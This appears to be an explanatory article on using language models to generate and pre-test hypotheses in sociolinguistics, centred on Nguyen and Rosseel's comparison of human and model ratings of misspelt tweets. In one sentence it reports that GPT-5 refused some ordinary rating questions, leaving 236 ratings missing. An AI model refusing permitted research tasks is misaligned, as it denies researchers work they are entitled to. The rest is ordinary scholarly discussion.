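# Using language models to generate and pre-test hypotheses in sociolinguistics, and checking the results with human participants

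## Measuring the social meaning of language, and where a model could enter a study

Sociolinguistics is the study of how speech and writing vary between people and situations, and what listeners and readers infer from that variation. To study these inferences, researchers often play recordings or show short texts to participants and ask what kind of person they imagine behind the words. These experiments take a long time to build and need many participants. Language models, computer systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, can rate the same texts within minutes. Some sociolinguists now suggest asking a model first, to find hypotheses or try out a design, and then testing the results with people. *Collaborative Growth* (2025), a review article on sociolinguistics and language models, argues that sociolinguists can both use the models and help develop them.

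The messages "See you tomorrow" and "See you 2morrow" say the same thing, but most readers will picture a different writer for each. In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, Nguyen and Rosseel (2025) used this pair, one of seventy, to compare how participants and models react to unconventional spelling. Participants rated the version with the digit as far less formal. Linguists call "tomorrow" and "2morrow" linguistic variants, which are alternative ways of saying the same thing. A variant's social meaning is what else it suggests about the writer or the occasion.

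Hall-Lew, Moore and Podesva (2021), in *Social Meaning and Linguistic Variation*, define social meaning as the set of inferences people can draw from how someone uses language in a particular interaction. One source of these inferences is indexicality, the process by which a form comes to point to something in the settings where people usually encounter it. In suburban Detroit, teenagers known as burnouts used double negatives ("I didn't do nothing") more than their jock schoolmates did, so a double negative there can point to the burnouts as a group, or to the rebellious stance they tended to take while using it. Another source is contrast with other forms the speaker or writer could have used. "2morrow" gets some of its force because the writer could have typed "tomorrow".

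The linguist Penelope Eckert uses the term "indexical field" for the range of social meanings that a form can carry. Context determines which of these meanings the form conveys.

The related term "language attitudes" mostly concerns whole varieties, such as a dialect or a street slang. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, use it for evaluations of a variety and for associations between the variety and kinds of people. They also cite research on the consequences of such attitudes, in which people often judged job candidates with a standard accent more hireable than candidates without one.

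### "Working" and "workin"

The two pronunciations of "working", with -ing or -in, show how wide an indexical field can be. Campbell-Kibler (2007), in *Accent, (ING), and the Social Logic of Listener Perceptions*, recorded eight university students in North Carolina and California in informal conversation and spliced each ending into short excerpts, making 32 pairs that differed only in -ing and -in. Fifty-five listeners discussed the recordings in small groups, and another 124 rated them online. For three speakers whom listeners placed in the South, -in made the accent sound stronger. Listeners connected both the accent and -in with the country, a lack of education and the word "redneck". For a fourth speaker, Jason, whom listeners described as urban or gay, -ing made the accent sound stronger.

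Listeners can also disagree about the same recording. In a further analysis of these data, Campbell-Kibler (2008), in *I'll be the judge of that*, reports that when a speaker called Elizabeth used -in, some listeners marked her as compassionate and others as condescending. When Valerie used -ing, some listeners thought she sounded more intelligent, while others thought she sounded less intelligent and anxious to impress. The two groups seem to agree about what the variant is for, but disagree about whether the speaker has the quality or is only putting it on. An average can hide this disagreement completely. If half the listeners rate a speaker one point higher on a scale of kindness and the other half rate her one point lower, the mean doesn't change, and a researcher who looks only at means will conclude that the variant had no social meaning there.

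### Speaker evaluation, concealed and open

Researchers usually measure such reactions with speaker evaluation, an experiment in which people rate a speaker or writer whose language has been varied while the content stays the same. The method goes back to a 1960 study of attitudes to English and French in Canada by Wallace Lambert and colleagues, whose procedure Soukup quotes at length in *On matching speaker (dis)guises*. Four bilingual men read a passage of philosophical prose aloud in both French and English, and two other men recorded one version each as filler. Participants heard the ten recordings in alternating languages, with each bilingual's two recordings as far apart as possible, and were not told that any voice would repeat. Because the speaker and text were the same, Lambert's team could attribute a difference between a man's English and French ratings to the language.

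Sociolinguists call the two versions guises, and they call a design that conceals the contrast from raters a matched guise. This concealment makes the method indirect, since participants believe they are judging people and so have less reason to hide an unpopular opinion about a language. (Other indirect methods, such as the Implicit Association Test, rely on reaction times.) The traits on the questionnaire usually fall under status, meaning roughly how much standing the speaker seems to have, or solidarity, meaning roughly how much warmth or fellow feeling the speaker arouses (Kircher and Zipp, 2022).

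The scales differ between studies. Soukup's later experiment on Austrian German used 22 five-point scales, each with opposite adjectives at its two ends. Campbell-Kibler used six-point scales followed by lists of descriptions to tick. Nguyen and Rosseel had participants rate formality and carefulness on a slider from 0 to 100 and type a guess at the writer's age.

Researchers hold content constant because it can easily affect listeners' ratings far more than the variant does. Campbell-Kibler's listeners described a speaker called Ivan as lazy 89 per cent of the time in a clip where he complains about the effort of going to a film, and never in a clip about his commitment to his work. Within the film clip, the difference between the two endings was much smaller (100 per cent with -in, 81 per cent with -ing) and was only a trend. Anyone who compared -in from one clip with -ing from the other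 would have measured the effect of the topic. Campbell-Kibler doubts that a perfectly neutral passage exists, and used four excerpts per speaker instead. With paired versions, researchers can also subtract one rating from the other to get a difference score, which removes whatever the shared wording adds equally to both.

In 2010, Soukup came to doubt that raters must be kept from knowing that the same person recorded both guises. She was preparing a matched-guise study of Arabic and Baluchi, a minority language in Oman, and had too few bilingual participants to spare any for a trial run. She and the woman who had recorded the voices therefore tested the recordings on the woman's nephew, without telling him who was speaking. He recognised his aunt and said she sounded like a totally different person in Baluchi, yet he still rated her as much less educated and slightly more likeable in that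 language. This is evidence from only one person, but it shows that a rater can recognise the speaker and still score the guises differently.

Soukup named the alternative the open guise, in which the researcher tells raters that they will hear different versions from the same speaker. She points out that speakers openly change style all the time, often to make a point, so comparing two styles of one speaker is an ordinary thing to do.

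Nguyen and Rosseel chose an open guise for a more practical reason. A participant might not notice a swapped letter, so they showed both versions of each tweet side by side and underlined the word that differed. This favours construct validity, the requirement that a test measure what it is said to measure, but it makes the task less realistic because spelling variants aren't underlined in a real timeline. An open guise shows which meanings people can supply once someone points to the contrast, but a researcher needs a matched guise to find out whether they would have reacted to it unprompted.

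### What it means to ask a model twenty times

A language model is first trained to assign a probability to every possible next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. Training adjusts the model until those probabilities fit a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. That collection probably includes many uses of "2morrow" and some complaints about such spellings, so a model can learn social associations both from usage and from comments on usage. In *What "language" is a language model a model of?*, Trott stresses that the collection is a biased sample, and that it matters which languages, dialects, registers and periods it includes.

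Developers then usually train the model further, on instructions and on people's preferences between answers, so that it responds to requests. Sociolinguistic experiments depend on this training. Nguyen and Rosseel tried models without it and got poor results, sometimes with no rating at all. The further training may change the associations the model learned from the text it was first trained on.

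A prompt is the text a researcher gives the model. Small changes in its wording can change the output, so Nguyen and Rosseel wrote four versions of each prompt. A simulated participant is a model prompted to answer as a person in a study would.

A setting called temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. The software divides each candidate word's score by the temperature *T* and converts the results to probabilities, so that candidate *i*, with score *z*ᵢ, is chosen with probability exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*). Suppose that at *T* = 1 the candidates for a formality rating are 20, 15 and 25, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At *T* = 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and as *T* approaches zero the rating is almost always 20. Nguyen and Rosseel set the temperature to 1 wherever the provider allowed it, reasoning that people would not repeat their own ratings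 exactly either.

One model, asked the same thing twenty times, can return twenty different ratings. Nguyen and Rosseel liken this to asking one person many times. Ratings from twenty people vary because each person's answers shift a little from one occasion to the next, and because people differ from one another in age, region, schooling and everything they have heard and read. Repeated runs of one model correspond at best to the first kind of variation. More runs therefore estimate the model's own average more precisely but add no information about differences between people.

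Raising the temperature does not fix this, because the extra variation does not reflect anyone's background. A researcher can describe different people in the prompts, each with an age and a home town, but needs data from real participants to know whether the simulated ones differ in the same way.

### The stages of a study

A speaker evaluation study starts from a hypothesis about what a variant suggests to listeners or readers. Researchers draw these hypotheses from earlier work, their own observations or open-ended questions to participants. Nguyen and Rosseel showed 493 participants tweets with unconventional spellings and asked for the first words that came to mind. Answers such as "relaxed", "teenager" and "sloppy" suggested measuring formality, age and carefulness. A model could produce similar lists for hundreds of variants at little cost, and might turn up meanings nobody has thought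 to ask about. Nguyen and Rosseel, and Oldenhof and colleagues, name this as a possible use. A blog post, *llms as behavioral study participants* (2025), suggests also using models to generate hypotheses about covariates, the background characteristics of participants that may change the result.

A model could also help prepare the materials. Nguyen and Rosseel needed short, neutral tweets in which only one word could vary in the relevant way, and they edited every tweet by hand. A model could draft candidates, or flag a sentence whose content already suggests that a schoolchild wrote it. *Systematic Framework of Application Methods for Large Language Models in Language Sciences* (2025) urges linguists to choose such uses based on their research question, rather than ad hoc, so that others can reproduce their work.

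In a pilot, or pre-test, researchers try out the materials, the questions or the whole design before the main study. Campbell-Kibler's group interviews served as a pilot, since the terms listeners used in them helped shape the online survey. A substitute for human pilot participants would be welcome in a small community, where anyone who takes part in the pilot can't take part in the experiment, a difficulty Soukup faced in Oman. A trial run on a model might reveal an ambiguous instruction, or a scale on which every text gets the same score.

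*LLMs as behavioral study participants* also suggests using models to explore the range of likely effects when planning how many people to recruit. Because repeated runs of a model have a narrow spread, this can lead researchers to recruit too few people. By a common rule of thumb, comparing two separate groups takes about 16σ²/δ² participants in each, where δ is the difference the researcher hopes to detect and σ is the standard deviation of the ratings. If the model's ratings spread half as widely as people's do, a researcher who uses them to estimate σ will recruit a quarter of the participants needed.

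During the main data collection, a model could replace some or all of the participants. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes the goal as accurate and verifiable data that researchers can use as if it came from human subjects. Most of the dispute concerns this stage and the next, in which researchers test a stated hypothesis on fresh data. A test run only on a model, however carefully planned, can confirm only a claim about that model. To extend the claim to listeners or readers, a researcher needs an independent reason to think that the model's responses match theirs in the case being studied.

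### Exploratory and confirmatory research

Exploratory research looks for patterns worth testing. Confirmatory research tests a claim using an analysis, both of which the researchers fixed before they saw the data. Researchers cannot properly use the same data for both. If a team tests seven kinds of spelling against ten traits and none has any real effect, it should still expect three or four of the seventy comparisons to look significant at the conventional 5 per cent threshold. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁷⁰, or about 97 per cent. This is tolerable in exploratory research, where a false positive leads to an unnecessary follow-up study, but a false positive published as a finding is an error.

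One such lead comes from Campbell-Kibler's project, where a small pilot suggested that Southern listeners heard -in as more polite than -ing (3.76 against 3.48 on a five-point scale), while other listeners leaned towards -ing (3.64 against 3.48). Because of this pattern, Campbell-Kibler recruited speakers and listeners in two regions for the main study. There, the listeners' region made no difference to any of the accent results. This does not refute the pilot, which concerned politeness, and Campbell-Kibler suspects that undergraduates aged 18 to 22 had too much in common. Still, the pilot alone would have made the regional divide look more general than it turned out to be.

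Proposals to use models rely heavily on this distinction. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* recommends simulations for pilots and exploratory work, where false positives do less harm. *Validating language models as study participants* accepts that informal checks of a model against human data can serve many exploratory tasks but lack the statistical guarantees that confirmatory research typically requires. Nguyen and Rosseel want any sociolinguistic pattern found in a model to be tested with human participants before anyone relies on it.

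With that safeguard, the later experiment can expose only associations that a model produces but people do not make. If people make an association that the model lacks, nobody tests it, and the gap goes unnoticed unless the researcher has also looked for hypotheses elsewhere.

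## Arguments for and against replacing participants with models

Researchers disagree about whether a study needs human participants at all, and those who promise to check a model's results with people have already taken a side. The four main positions each rest on a different idea of what a model's answers can show about human listeners and readers.

Some researchers think models can replace participants. Grossmann, Feinberg and colleagues (2023), in *AI and the transformation of social science research*, wrote that models "may supplant human participants for data collection". As a fallback, they suggested using simulated participants to generate hypotheses and then confirming those hypotheses in human populations. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, quoted similar hopes from psychology and design research, and mentioned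 a company that advertises user research "without the users".

Others would use models only before the human study, to find hypotheses and try out materials. Nguyen and Rosseel take this position. Lin mostly does too, and values models for quick prototyping before more expensive human experiments. A third group would include model answers in the main data, as long as researchers also collect human answers and use them to correct the model's error statistically.

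Finally, some hold that a model's output is not evidence about people. Juan Luis Gastaldi of ETH Zürich came close to this view in a talk at a July 2025 seminar. According to the seminar report, *Linguistics and Language Models* by Rogers, Schneider and colleagues, he argued that language models have "no a priori cognitive import" and that studying them empirically has no epistemological grounds.

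An objection can refute one of these positions without refuting another. If models replace participants, their answers have to be right in cases nobody has checked. But a researcher who uses a model only to choose what to test can tolerate many wrong answers.

### The case for replacement

Replacing participants with models can save money, though for some studies the savings are small. Nguyen and Rosseel recruited 230 participants on the crowdsourcing site Prolific and paid each of them £1.35, a total of about £310 before any fees. The savings grow with the number of questions. Nguyen and Rosseel asked about only three social attributes because even those took more than 9,000 ratings, and thirty would have taken more than 90,000.

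Models can also rate more items than people, who tire. Each participant in that study rated 21 pairs of tweets, while a model can rate all seventy on every attribute, plus any more that a researcher writes. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) criticizes the idea of replacing participants with models, but lists this among its attractions, along with the claim that models need fewer incentives than people to give reliable answers.

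Models could also stand in for people whom researchers can't easily study. Grossmann and colleagues suggest using them for situations that are dangerous or infeasible to study with participants, such as space travel or the behaviour of online sexual predators. Sociolinguists are more likely to have trouble reaching a small speech community, like the Baluchi speakers Soukup needed in Oman. The argument is weaker for such a community, because it has often written little that a model could learn from, and there are few human answers to check the results against.

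A deeper argument comes from *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2025), which claims that every language model is a model of a variety of language. A variety here is a population of texts, including speech, that share certain external circumstances: who produced them (dialect), in what situation (register) and when (period). Scottish novels by twentieth-century women are a variety, and so is English as a whole. Training data is a sample from some variety, even if nobody has identified which one, and the quality of the model depends on how well the sample represents that variety. If this is right, a good model of a variety should capture much of what sociolinguists study, such as which forms occur together and in what kinds of text.

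Grieve and colleagues claim that language models are models of varieties of language, but they don't argue for replacing participants. Their claim supports replacement less than it might seem to, because a model of a variety represents what people say and write. Speaker evaluation studies measure what listeners and readers infer, and people never write down most of those inferences.

Grieve and colleagues also develop the complaint that training text leans towards standard varieties. If a collection meant to represent American English comes mostly from educated, middle-class white writers in coastal cities, they expect a model trained on it to be biased against under-represented groups, such as speakers of African American English in the South. Further training for chat also shifts the model towards a kind of dialogue that they consider less diverse and more artificial than everyday conversation.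 They propose training on well-chosen text from the target variety. This might work for a dialect with plenty of written material, but Rogers and colleagues point out that many languages are only spoken or have no standard spelling.

Nguyen and Rosseel give a reason to expect that a model's training text contains some human reactions. People learn social meanings partly from the bottom up, by repeatedly encountering a form with certain speakers and in certain situations, a process linguists call enregisterment. They also learn from the top down, through explicit remarks about language, such as a teacher's complaint that "gr8" is lazy. The training text contains both kinds of material, and training on people's preferences between answers probably adds to what the model learns. However, Nguyen and Rosseel call these similarities between human and model learning superficial, because human learning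 is rooted in lived experience.

### Lin's six fallacies

Lin argues that the case for replacement depends on six fallacies. They differ a good deal in how much damage they do.

The "token prediction as human intelligence" fallacy is to treat skill at predicting the next word as the kind of intelligence people have. A model has no experience of the things its words refer to and no intention to communicate. Given the prompt "Mao Zedong was", it returns a likely continuation, and a model trained on different text might return a very different one. A person reading a misspelt tweet can also draw on memories that a model lacks, such as being marked down for spelling by a teacher.

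But a researcher who only wants to predict ratings can accept all this and still use a model. Lin partly concedes this, writing that the mistake may matter less if models behave like the average person anyway. Knowing that a model lacks experience is also a poor way to predict what it can produce. Lin named mathematical reasoning as something models cannot truly replicate without experience, but models now prove theorems that mathematicians had long tried and failed to prove.

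The average human fallacy is the assumption that models behave like the average person. Developers train models to be accurate and helpful, and often to outperform people, while human participants are biased and settle for a rough understanding of what they read. The training text over-represents young, Western and publicly expressive writers. Further training tends to give models similar personalities, high in agreeableness and low in neuroticism.

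Grossmann and colleagues point out that social scientists want models that retain society's biases, so that they can study them, while engineers have ethical reasons to remove those biases. This conflict is a serious problem for research on language attitudes, which often aims to measure prejudice. Difference scores remove the error if further training raises all of a model's ratings by, say, ten points, but they will be too small if that training has taught the model to rate people who write "workin" no lower than anyone else. A researcher could avoid this by using a model that has had no further training, but such models gave Nguyen and Rosseel poor results.

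If the ratings match, concluding that the model and the participants arrived at them in the same way is the "alignment as explanation" fallacy. Lin compares digital and mechanical clocks, which show the same time by different means. Philip Resnik made a similar point about laboratory animals at the seminar that Rogers and colleagues report. Medical researchers study cancer in mice and cardiovascular disease in rats because they have independent reasons to think the findings will carry over to people, not just because the symptoms are similar.

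Others at the seminar were more hopeful. Adele Goldberg described a model that reproduced English's gradual shift from "uncles and aunts" to "aunts and uncles", even though its training text left out closely related phrases. She sees models as a rich resource for testing theories of language. Results like this show that text contains a lot of historical patterning, but leave open whether people use those patterns as the model does. Researchers can look for hypotheses without settling that question. It matters much more if they rely on the model for an untested dialect, because if the model and people work differently, there is less reason to expect their agreement in old cases to extend to new ones.

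Lin's anthropomorphism fallacy, crediting a model with beliefs or a mind, is mostly a fault in how researchers describe models, and careful researchers can avoid it. But it also affects how they count participants. Lin rejects the idea that each model can act as only one participant, because the same model can answer as a teenager or a pensioner when prompted to. This seems to conflict with Nguyen and Rosseel's comparison of repeated runs to one person answering many times, but their prompts did not describe a person for the model to answer as.

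A researcher commits the identity essentialisation fallacy by prompting a model with a label such as "Black woman" as if it came with a fixed set of behaviours. Lin prefers fuller descriptions, such as one of a young entrepreneur from Atlanta who is passionate about sustainable fashion. But sociolinguists still need categories, since they compare listeners by age, region and class. A longer description also requires the researcher to invent more, and Lin admits that it may reflect their presumptions about which parts of an identity matter.

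The hardest objection for defenders of replacement to answer is that it commits the substitution fallacy, which is to treat models as a primary tool for revealing the human mind. To generalise from a model to people, researchers have to check its answers against human data, so the study still needs participants. Defenders can reply that one check might justify many uses, just as people don't test a thermometer against another one before every reading.

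The thermometer reply works to the extent that new cases resemble the ones already checked. A model whose ratings match people's for "gr8" and "l8" may well match them for "w8", but that is little reason to trust its ratings of double negatives in Detroit. Lin adds that attitudes shift while the training text stays the same, so even a good match can go out of date. Still, the reply counts against the view that model output is no evidence about people. If a model has matched human ratings on many spellings, its rating of the next one gives some reason to expect a similar rating from people, whatever goes on inside the model.

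### Speaking for a group

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, argue that current training makes models misleading substitutes for members of a demographic group in two ways. First, models misportray the group. Web text seldom records who wrote it, so a passage that mentions a blind person may well be by a sighted writer. A model answering as a blind person will therefore tend to produce what outsiders imagine. When they asked GPT-4 how a person with impaired vision views immigration, its answer included "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Second, models flatten the group by losing the differences within it, such as those between Black and white women.

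A set of studies with 3,200 human participants compared free-text answers from four models with answers from group members speaking for themselves and from outsiders imitating them. One question asked what it is like to belong to the group. The studies compared each model's answers on six measures, giving 24 comparisons per identity. When the models answered as a white person, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The same was true in 18 comparisons for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. The models did not misportray groups in this way on more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a post was toxic, because identity made little difference to the answers.

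Misportrayal may be a smaller problem for speaker evaluation than for interviews, because rating a tweet for formality is much closer to judging a post than to describing life as a woman in America. In some studies, researchers even want an outsider's view. Researchers who study language attitudes often ask what people who don't speak a dialect think of those who do, and text by outsiders is a reasonable source for that.

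Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the training objective, which they say rewards a model for producing the more likely text. The usual objective, cross-entropy, penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. Suppose a sentence continues one way in 70 per cent of texts and another way in the rest. If the model gives the common continuation a probability of *q*, the average penalty is −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*), which is lowest at *q* = 0.7, at about 0.61, and rises to 0.76 at *q* = 0.9. A model that met the objective perfectly would, however, keep the minority answer at its true rate. Wang and colleagues did find flattening in their experiments, but its cause may lie elsewhere, perhaps in imperfect learning, later training, or a low temperature that favours the most likely words.

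Wang and colleagues also tried partial fixes. Prompting with a name such as Darnell Pierre, instead of "Black man", often brought the answers closer to those of group members, and a higher temperature reduced the flattening, but neither removed the problem. They tested models from 2023 and make no claim about other kinds of training, such as training on text that records its author's identity. Much of their objection is ethical and concerns full replacement, which they connect with a long history of outsiders speaking for marginalised groups. They accept that researchers may still want to supplement human participants with models, for instance in pilot studies.

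### Illusions of understanding

Messeri and Crockett worry about how trusting such tools affects a field, even when the answers are accurate. They describe three ways in which scientists may come to believe they understand more than they do. One is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which someone who can predict a result may think they can also explain it. A linguist whose model predicts that "2morrow" will seem informal still has to work out why. Another is the illusion of objectivity, in which scientists believe that a model can represent everyone's point of view, although it reflects the views of its developers and those expressed in its training text.

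The illusion of exploratory breadth, which is mistaking the hypotheses a tool can handle for all the hypotheses there are, also affects researchers who use models only to find hypotheses. Messeri and Crockett give a precedent from social science, where self-report questionnaires became more common than measures of behaviour as online studies spread, because questionnaires are easy to put online. Sociolinguists who took their ideas from models might similarly drift towards spelling and vocabulary in written English, and away from intonation or the local meanings that an ethnographer learns by spending months in a school, even if they confirmed every hypothesis with people.

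Messeri and Crockett don't think better models will remove these risks, which come from the way scientists trust one another and share knowledge. One reply is that other tools also narrow research, as their own example shows, and that researchers can still get ideas from fieldwork and participants. Their later article, *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, drew a more pointed response. *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability* calls their critique "correct but incomplete" because it doesn't distinguish models that replace participants from models that make it easier to study a wider range of people. A model that drafts test sentences for human raters would be the second kind. In *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, Crockett (2026) still wants researchers to question the uncritical embrace of AI, but also to work out what kind of automation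 would serve them.

### The proposal of Nguyen and Rosseel

Nguyen and Rosseel suggest only that it is worth exploring further whether sociolinguists could use models for "hypothesis generation or pre-testing of experiments". They describe their study as just a first step, and it did not try either use.

Nguyen and Rosseel found that human and model ratings generally correlated strongly, though much less so for difference scores. They see a risk that people will misread the strong correlations as a justification for replacing human participants in linguistic studies. They regard model data as a potentially interesting new resource for sociolinguistics, but think its patterns still need validation in experiments with real participants.

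Nguyen and Rosseel prefer to say that models "encode" social meanings rather than "perceive" them, because they do not want anyone to equate a model's ratings with human social judgement. People who perceive a writer as young or careless are making a social judgement that draws on their experience of living among others, whereas a model's associations come from statistical patterns in its training text and from the process that fitted the model to them.

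If a paper reports that a model "perceives" "workin" as friendly, readers can easily assume that listeners do too. Using "encodes" instead also makes that assumption less likely. However, "encodes" implies something about the inside of the model, and Nguyen and Rosseel measured only its answers. They leave the question of how a model stores these associations to future research.

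## People and models rating the same spelling variants

Nguyen and Rosseel's spelling experiment, first posted in November 2025 and since revised, is probably the closest match so far between a human and a model experiment on individual linguistic variants. People and models rated identical tweets under nearly identical instructions, so differences in the materials can't explain a disagreement between them. Other researchers had already compared models with people on dialects, but Nguyen and Rosseel point out that those comparisons either gave the models different texts from the ones participants had seen or relied on general trends in earlier human research.

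### Seventy pairs of tweets

After their pilot, Nguyen and Rosseel measured formality, carefulness and the writer's age. They expected unconventional spelling to lower all three.

Nguyen and Rosseel chose seven types of spelling variation. Two reflect pronunciation: dropping the g in words like "workin", and repeating letters for a sound that speakers can draw out, as in "baaaad". Three have no counterpart in speech but look deliberate: repeating letters for a sound that can't be drawn out ("bestttt"), leaving out vowels ("wknd") and using digits ("gr8"). The last two look like typos: swapping letters ("certianly") and hitting a neighbouring key ("shpuld"). They caution that nobody can establish a writer's intention from the text alone.

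Each type had five words, and each word appeared in two tweets, which gives seventy pairs. The second tweet guards against results that depend on the content of a single message. To keep the material realistic, Nguyen and Rosseel chose words that Twitter users in the London area had spelt in these ways.

In September 2023, Nguyen and Rosseel recruited participants who were born in the UK and had English as their first language. They excluded ten people who took too long and three who gave a location outside the UK, which left 217. Each participant saw 21 pairs of tweets, one for each combination of spelling type and attribute, and rated both tweets in each pair. This produced 9,114 ratings (217 × 21 × 2), or about 22 for each tweet on each attribute.

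Nguyen and Rosseel then put the same questions to twelve models, ranging from two small versions of Google's Gemma 2 to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The prompt told the model that it was a participant in an experiment and asked for its immediate associations. A few details had to differ from the human version. Models typed a number where people had moved a slider, saw tags around the key word where people had seen an underline, and had to answer even if unsure. (GPT-5 still refused some questions, and 236 of its 9,114 ratings are missing from the version with pairs.)

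The comparison is more trustworthy because Nguyen and Rosseel did not tune their prompts. Rewording a prompt until the answers match the human data would overstate the agreement. The human ratings were also unpublished when developers trained these models, so the models can't have memorised them.

A model might also rate "nvr" as careless because it does not recognise the word. To check this, Nguyen and Rosseel asked each model for the standard spelling of every variant. Most models got all of them right, and only the smallest Gemma model scored below 90 per cent.

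### What participants inferred

Changing a single word strongly affected participants' ratings. On average, they rated conventional tweets 66.2 out of 100 for formality and unconventional ones 22.0. For carefulness, the averages were 74.8 and 32.8. Their average guess for the writer's age was 33.3 for conventional tweets and 22.4 for unconventional ones.

The size of the effect varied from pair to pair. "See you tomorrow" scored 71.2 for formality and "See you 2morrow" 10.7, a drop of 60.5 points. "Oh how cool" scored 50.4, and spelling the last word "cooool" lowered the score by 35 points. To agree with people in detail, a model has to predict that unconventional spelling lowers the score and also which changes lower it more.

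### How closely the models agreed

Nguyen and Rosseel measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings. For each attribute, they calculated the average human rating and the average model rating of each of the 140 tweets, then ranked the tweets by each average. Without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d*ᵢ is the gap between a tweet's two ranks and *n* is the number of tweets. It equals 1 when the two orders are identical and is close to 0 when they are unrelated. They repeated the calculation with the seventy difference scores and averaged each set of correlations over the three attributes.

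| Model | Raw ratings, tweets in pairs | Difference scores, tweets in pairs | Difference scores, tweets shown singly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.845 | 0.524 | 0.166 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.825 | 0.414 | 0.174 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.831 | 0.579 | 0.102 |

An earlier version of the paper reported higher correlations for the raw ratings, such as 0.901 for GPT-5, but the same correlations for the difference scores. People tend to remember the raw figures. In their review of earlier work, Oldenhof and colleagues, who include Nguyen and Rosseel, write that the study found "strong correlations".

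The difference scores are a better guide to whether a model has learned what each spelling suggests, because even random ratings correlate well with the raw human ratings if they separate the two kinds of spelling. The best models' difference scores agreed moderately with people's. Across the twelve models, this agreement tended to be highest for carefulness and lowest for age.

It is less clear which model did best. Nguyen and Rosseel name GPT-5 and Claude as the closest to the human ratings, but DeepSeek-V3.1 has the highest correlation on difference scores. The ranking is uncertain because, with seventy pairs, a correlation of 0.52 on one attribute has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.33 to 0.68, which easily covers the gap between GPT-5's and DeepSeek's correlations. DeepSeek's correlation also fell from 0.579 to 0.440 when they set the temperature to 0.

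Larger and newer models did not always do better. Within Meta's Llama family, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had a correlation of 0.480 on difference scores, compared with 0.318 for the much larger Llama 3.1 and 0.250 for the more recent Llama 4 Maverick. The two small Gemma models, however, had the lowest correlations of all, at about 0.21.

### Why showing both versions raised agreement

Every model's ratings agreed more with participants' ratings when the prompt contained both versions of a tweet. For GPT-5, the correlation on raw ratings rose from 0.654 with single tweets to 0.845 with pairs, and the correlation on difference scores more than tripled.

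One likely reason is that a rating scale needs a reference point. It is hard to say how formal "What are you doing?" is without knowing what to compare it with. Any tweet is informal compared with a legal contract, for example. GPT-4o rated the conventional versions 6.3 points more formal than the unconventional ones when it was shown tweets one at a time, and 24.6 points more formal when it was shown them in pairs. DeepSeek's gap for carefulness grew from 22.6 to 52.8 points.

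Sterner and Teufel (2025) argue in *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching* that scores people give to isolated sentences aren't comparable, because the raters never saw the sentences side by side. They recommend using minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ in only one way.

Wider gaps alone would not raise the correlation on difference scores, because Spearman's measure uses only the order of the scores. Doubling every difference, for example, would leave it unchanged. Pairing must also have brought the order of the model's differences closer to the order of the human differences, perhaps because two ratings from the same prompt share more of their error.

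Suppose the true effect of spelling varies between pairs of tweets with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a model's ratings reflect these effects exactly, except for an error in each rating with the same standard deviation. If the two errors in a pair are independent, the difference score has a variance of 100 from the true effects and 200 from error, so its Pearson correlation with the true effects is only √(100/300), or 0.58. If the errors correlate at 0.9, because the model places both tweets on the same scale, the error variance falls to 20 and the correlation rises to √(100/120), or 0.91.

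The other reason is that participants had seen pairs too. People tend to see two options as more different when they evaluate them together than separately, which is known as distinction bias. The participants' large gap between 66.2 and 22.0 may therefore come partly from the layout, and a model that saw one tweet at a time was doing a different task from theirs. Nguyen and Rosseel did not ask people to rate single tweets, so the low correlations for single tweets don't show that models judge such tweets badly.

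Research on other tasks suggests that comparison does not always help. *MENLO* (2025), which evaluates how native-like text is in 47 languages, reports that models scored responses much more reliably when given two side by side. But *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) found no improvement from prompting models to compare texts instead of scoring them one by one. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found neither method consistently better for judging replies to hate speech. The last two papers had models choose between texts, whereas Nguyen and Rosseel asked for a score for each tweet, so the results don't directly conflict.

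Comparison can also exaggerate social judgements. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) found that models rated two dialects further apart when the dialects were presented together than when they were presented separately. A researcher who wants to predict the results of a human experiment should therefore present the material to the model as participants will see it, even if another layout produces clearer differences.

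### Typos and deliberate spellings

Averages over all seventy pairs don't show whether a model distinguishes one kind of unconventional spelling from another. The next table gives the average drop in each rating when a tweet contained the unconventional spelling. GPT-5, in the version with pairs, represents the models. Formality and carefulness are in points out of 100, and age is in years.

| Type of spelling | Formality: people | Formality: GPT-5 | Carefulness: people | Carefulness: GPT-5 | Age: people | Age: GPT-5 |
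|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped g ("workin") | 47 | 42 | 41 | 53 | 11.7 | 10.5 |
| Lengthened sound ("baaaad") | 47 | 38 | 32 | 55 | 11.9 | 12.7 |
| Repeated letter ("bestttt") | 45 | 40 | 37 | 60 | 12.9 | 11.7 |
| Missing vowels ("wknd") | 49 | 36 | 43 | 60 | 12.6 | 11.7 |
| Digit ("gr8") | 56 | 49 | 34 | 62 | 12.1 | 12.9 |
| Swapped letters ("certianly") | 30 | 33 | 50 | 72 | 7.6 | 10.9 |
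| Neighbouring key ("shpuld") | 36 | 31 | 57 | 73 | 7.6 | 10.5 |

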